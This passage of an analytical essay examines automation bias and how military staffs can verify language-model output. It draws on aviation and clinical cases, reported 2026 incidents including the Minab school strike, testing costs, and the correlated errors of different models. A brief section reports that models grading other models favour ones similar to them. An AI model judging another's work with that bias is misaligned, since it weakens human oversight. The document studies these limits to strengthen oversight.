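The problem is worse when a system has several rare types of failure, because the Berlin students who had practised with one type were no better prepared for another. If there were ten independent types, each occurring in 1% of uses, trainees would meet about four of them on average in 50 uses, and fewer than one trainee in 10,000 would meet all ten.

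A failure too rare to appear reliably in training may still be frequent in operations. If each of the 25,000 reports that the 101st's brigade put through AI counted as one use, a failure that occurs in 1% of uses would have happened about 250 times in ten days.

Pilots have the same sampling problem, since few of them will ever have a real engine fire. Airlines solve it by simulating engine fires in training, which they can do because engineers have already identified fire as a possible failure. Instructors who train people to use language models must also simulate failures, but they can simulate only the ones they know about.

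A class can help to build the missing list. If 30 trainees each use the model 50 times, the 1% failure will appear in about 15 of their 1,500 answers. Individual trainees may not recognise a pattern, but an instructor who collects and checks all the answers probably will, and can then plant the failure in the next course. The checking takes time, and the list will need updating when the model changes. A staff college that ran the same exercise each term could still collect this evidence with little extra effort, provided its instructors knew the correct answers.

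### Restricting the model to tested tasks

If the difficulty is that officers can ask a language model for anything, a headquarters could limit its use to a few staff tasks. It would fix the model version, test each task on cases with known answers, and record where the tool fails. Instructors could then plant those failures in exercises and teach rules for using the tool that would hold until the next approved change. For those tasks, they could again use the training methods that work in cockpits.

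Probasco and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with using language models for decision support, as long as developers scope them carefully to a defined set of tasks. They object only to all-purpose assistants that users are tempted to apply to untested tasks. Some existing tools are much narrower than these assistants. One uses imagery to show which ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see. REASON, an American intelligence research programme, aims only to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions.

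The 101st's brigade also restricted what its models did, but it based the restrictions on its staff's experience rather than on measured error rates. A headquarters would have to pay for testing to get those rates.

About 300 test cases without a failure would give 95% confidence that a model fails in less than 1% of uses. A division that wanted a model for 12 tasks would need 3,600 cases. If an experienced officer took 20 minutes to mark each one, the marking would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks full-time. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the division would need ten times as many cases. It would have to repeat the tests for each new version, or keep an old model with faults such as Donovan's guessed movement times while better ones appeared. A central organisation could do the testing for many divisions, and software could do some of the marking, although another language model might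 make the same errors it was supposed to find.

The test results would also hold only for conditions like those in the test cases. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that learned to identify flooded buildings from images of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. A summarising tool that passed its tests on reports from a European exercise might do worse with reports from an ally who uses different abbreviations. Limiting the tool to one task does not fully limit its input, because a field report can contain almost anything.

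Restriction would remove some of the benefits as well. A tool limited to one task may not have the information to flag a problem outside it, such as the fuel shortage the model flagged in the Command and General Staff College war game. Replacing the chat window with a form would keep officers within the tested tasks, but they could no longer ask why the tool had left something out. Officers might also open the general-purpose portal in another window. A restriction that slows work needs enforcement, and commanders who want a warning order within half an hour may be reluctant to provide it.

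EASA suggests a way to limit the expense of qualifying AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A tool whose output people rely on without that check should meet a standard that matches the risk. A headquarters could apply the same division by letting officers use a general model for drafts that a colleague will check line by line, and requiring testing for summaries that go straight to the commander. The number of uses in the first group would depend on how much work full verification takes.

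Limiting a language model's use on the basis of tests suits frequent tasks with answers that an examiner can mark, such as extracting unit positions from reports or finding missing paragraphs in an order. Framing the problem and comparing courses of action have no set answers to mark against, so a headquarters could not establish an error rate for them in the same way. It would have to bar the model from those tasks or accept that officers will use it for them without tested limits.

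## Having something independent to check against

A trainee learning to overrule a machine needs reliable information to check it against when making a decision. Trainees had this in the experiments where training clearly reduced errors. The Illinois students could glance at gauges that were always right, and the Berlin students could open any reading with a click.

Training people to verify automation assumes that they have another source to check, can check it in time, and will not find the same mistake there. A nearby check is not enough by itself, since the pilots who saw the false fire message had five other indicators and still shut the engine down. But all the training that reduced automation errors did so on tasks where such a check was available.

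### How hard it is to verify

*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2016), a review of 40 studies, proposes describing this difference between tasks in terms of verification complexity, or how hard it is to find out whether the machine is right. Verification complexity rises with the number of facts a person has to find and the number they must hold in mind at once to reach a verdict. A pilot can confirm an altitude by comparing two numbers, but an officer confirming that a convoy will arrive by dawn needs the length of the route, the state of the roads, the speed of the slowest vehicle, the refuelling halts and the departure time.

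Lyell and Coiera tested a common view among psychologists who study automation, that automation bias arises only when people have several tasks at once. They searched 890 papers and kept the 40 studies in which participants could both verify the automation and do the task by hand. Only six came from health care. The bias also appeared among people with a single task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring, and when the answer was hard to verify.

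The evidence for this link is suggestive. Lyell and Coiera rated task complexity themselves, the studies measured the bias in different ways, and few compared it statistically with a group that had no automation. The Berlin results weakly support the link, since students skipped slightly more checks when a diagnosis took more steps to confirm. A later prescribing experiment with 120 medical students (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) complicates the explanation. Students who made omission errors reported a lower mental load than those who made none, so they may have put in too little effort rather than run out of capacity.

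Because people make more of these errors with highly accurate aids, Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue". That may put too much weight on training. If people skip checks because checking is laborious, software that shows the original report beside each claim could help as much as a course.

### Three airspeed probes and one cloud

Checks are easiest in cockpits, because designers install several instruments to measure the same thing, but those instruments can still fail for the same reason. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet when its airspeed readings began to disagree. The aircraft had three airspeed probes feeding separate systems, but all three were the same model and flew through the same cloud. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded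 in its final report (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked them.

The flight computers detected the disagreement and disconnected the autopilot. The pilot flying then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The crew did have information that did not come from the airspeed probes, namely the angle of the nose and the power of the engines, which together largely determine how fast an aircraft flies. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on this and required pilots at that height to set climb power and a nose angle of five degrees. The crew did not carry it out, and the BEA found that the co-pilots had never practised it at high altitude. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute and a stall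 warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall.

Pilots therefore need to know which source to believe when two disagree. In *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts*, Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt (2021) argue that flight training concentrates on cross-checking and could do much more to teach pilots how to choose between conflicting sources. They reviewed 51 publications, surveyed 108 pilots about conflicting weather, traffic and navigation information, and tested 36 Boeing 737 pilots with staged conflicts in a simulator.

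Their recommendations begin with how each source gets its information. One common weather display updates slowly, so a storm it shows to the left of the route may already be straight ahead. A traffic display may warn of an aircraft 100 feet directly below when it is showing the pilot's own aircraft. Pilots who know these weaknesses can work out which reading is wrong.

Training should cover missing information separately. Carroll and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Li in which people treated a missing item much as they treated one that agreed with everything else. Carroll and colleagues suggest that pilots should assume the missing source would have disagreed and consider what they would do then. Instructors could easily stage conflicts between sources, for example by altering a preflight weather briefing so that it contradicts the airport's broadcast. The paper does not test whether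 pilots trained this way resolve conflicts better. It cites research in which conflicting information made pilots cross-check more but often left them less confident in their decisions.

### Answers that arrive late

A doctor's independent evidence is often conclusive, but it takes longer to arrive. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, whatever the software marked. A second laboratory test can also provide an independent check if it uses a separate sample. If red blood cells burst while a nurse is drawing blood, they release potassium and make the patient's level look dangerously high. A fresh sample exposes this error, which retesting the same tube would repeat.

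Hospitals also learn about false alarms raised by screening software sooner than they learn about cancers the software led radiologists to miss. When radiologists recall a woman, further tests usually reveal a false alarm within weeks. A woman they clear has no further tests, so a missed cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or at the next screening, which may be two or three years later. At the time of the decision, the radiologist has only the images and the patient's record.

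### Where a military staff can look

| | Cockpit | Clinic | Military staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check data | Other instruments, the view outside, air traffic control | The image or record, further tests, biopsy, follow-up | Original reports, other staff sections, new reconnaissance |
| Time to obtain them | Seconds | Minutes to years | Minutes to days, and sometimes impossible |
| How sources come to share an error | The same type of sensor fails in the same weather | Two tests use the same sample, or two readers see the same marks | Several reports repeat one sighting or one database record |
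| Whether the truth emerges | Nearly always | Usually, if doctors follow the patient up | Sometimes never |

A staff officer can most easily check the model's summary against the original reports, though this catches only the model's errors, not those of the unit that sent the reports. Other staff sections can help if they have their own information, but an officer who has read only the summary cannot check it independently. New reconnaissance is the most independent source and the hardest to obtain, because it takes time and may put a crew at risk.

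Military reports, unlike instrument readings, also get repeated by others. Suppose a drone crew reports ten tanks in a wood. The battalion repeats the sighting to the brigade, the brigade to the division, and an intelligence summary repeats it again. A language model that searches the files finds four documents mentioning the tanks, and an officer who checks its citations finds that all four support the claim, though they all come from one sighting. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and the remedy is to ask who saw the tanks, how and when.

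*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act. An analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites CNN's four anonymous sources. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). If a headquarters had repeated the claim in its own summary, that summary would have looked to the next reader like a second source.

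When staff officers ask a model to compare courses of action, they can independently check only the facts behind its judgement, such as enemy positions, and even those facts go out of date when the enemy moves.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports count at least 123 children.

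The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November, although lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's report that the military had postponed a related review of the intelligence. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

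O'Connor summarises these press reports as blaming outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays the most detailed of them, by Bloomberg, which cites officials involved in the unreleased review:

- **Outdated intelligence.** American databases listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings.
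- **Ignored warnings.** An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. The remarks never reached the people who planned the strike, so "ignored" may be the wrong word.
- **Over-reliance on AI.** Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and recommending targets. Some expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why.

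Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump told reporters in March that he believed Iran had hit the school. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

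If Bloomberg's sources are right about what users expected, users took the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the record was sound, much as the Berlin students did when their aid raised no alarm. Comparing Maven's recommendation with the targeting database would not have helped, because the outdated entry had come from the military's own records. Independent evidence was easy to find, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

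The case for blaming AI is weaker than the headlines suggest, because the database was wrong before Maven used it and planners have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database checks had failed to catch the error because the databases did not show the embassy's new location.

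Software may have contributed mainly by speeding up targeting. Torpey reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace of more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch. A course on automation bias would have done little to help a targeting officer who had no time to check another source and no colleague assigned to do it.

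According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, Central Command has changed Maven since the strike so that it can reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and the targeting process now uses more publicly available information. The public information is the more valuable addition, because it does not come from the databases that were wrong. Maven still cannot correct those databases. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. However, the checks also give users more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

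### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything, so a staff needs a way to choose. A check pays when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the harm the error would do, exceeds the cost of checking:

p × d × H > C

By this rule, an officer who leaves a trivial claim unchecked in a reliable summary is not complacent but is saving time sensibly.

Suppose a model writes a summary with 40 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Suppose also that comparing a claim with the original report takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. Checking all 40 claims would take two hours, which is too long for a headquarters that wants a warning order out in 30 minutes.

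Checking a single claim is worthwhile if an error would do more harm than losing 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) minutes of work, or a little over three hours. An error in the arrival time of a routine report would seldom do that much harm, but an error in a bridge's weight limit might. If eight of the 40 claims matter that much, checking them takes 24 minutes and reduces the chance that at least one of the eight is wrong from 15% to about 3%.

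Suppose the original report is wrong for another 2% of claims, and that a 15-minute call to the unit that sent it would reveal half of these mistakes.

| Check on one claim | Time | What it finds | Pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the original report | 3 minutes | 80% of the model's mistakes | 3 hours |
| Same, with a model that errs a tenth as often | 3 minutes | 80% of the model's mistakes | 31 hours |
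| Call the unit that sent the report | 15 minutes | Half of the unit's mistakes | 25 hours |

As models improve, checking their claims against the original reports becomes less useful, but calling the unit remains as useful as before. An officer with a better model should therefore spend a larger share of the available time checking whether the reports are true.

The rule can also justify checks that seem to take too long. If comparing each target against a recent satellite image and an online map took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Working ten-hour days, 25 people could finish in a day, and the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team could finish in 25. The work would be worth doing even if only one of the 1,000 targets were a school.

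The rule depends on numbers that staffs mostly have to guess, especially the error rate for a particular kind of claim. It also covers only what the summary contains. To look for omissions, an officer could pick 60 reports at random from those that ought to be in the summary and check whether they are. If all 60 are there, the officer can be about 95% confident that the model has left out fewer than 5% of such reports. The officer has to choose the reports without the model's help, or the sample may leave out the same reports the model did.

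### Asking a second language model

Asking another model takes seconds, so by this rule it is worth doing even when little is at stake. How strongly its agreement supports the first model's answer depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models overlapped heavily even when the models came from different companies.

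*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also finds that a model judging other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it, which is a problem for anyone who uses one model to grade another.

Some of the overlap in errors may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Both studies also predate the current generation of models and used mostly questions with set answers. They show that a staff should not assume that two models' errors are independent, but they don't show how much those errors would overlap on a field report.

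Suppose two models each get 5% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they agree on an answer, the chance that it is wrong is about 0.1%. Suppose instead that the second model also errs on 40% of the questions the first gets wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is then about 1.3%. That is much better than 5%, but 14 times the rate an officer would expect if they assumed the errors were independent. Agreement between two radiologists who see the same software marks is likewise weaker evidence than agreement between two who work independently.

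The Lahore group's traffic light suggests that other models can catch at least some planted errors. But a false report in the files will mislead both models, even if their developers trained them differently. A second model is therefore most useful when it has different information. If it can compare the summary with the original reports, it can catch a misquoted time or a missing minefield. If it can search recent imagery or public maps, it might find a school at an address that the targeting database lists as a barracks. A model that sees only the first model's summary can judge whether the summary is plausible, but it would usually miss an outdated record, because outdated records tend to look plausible.
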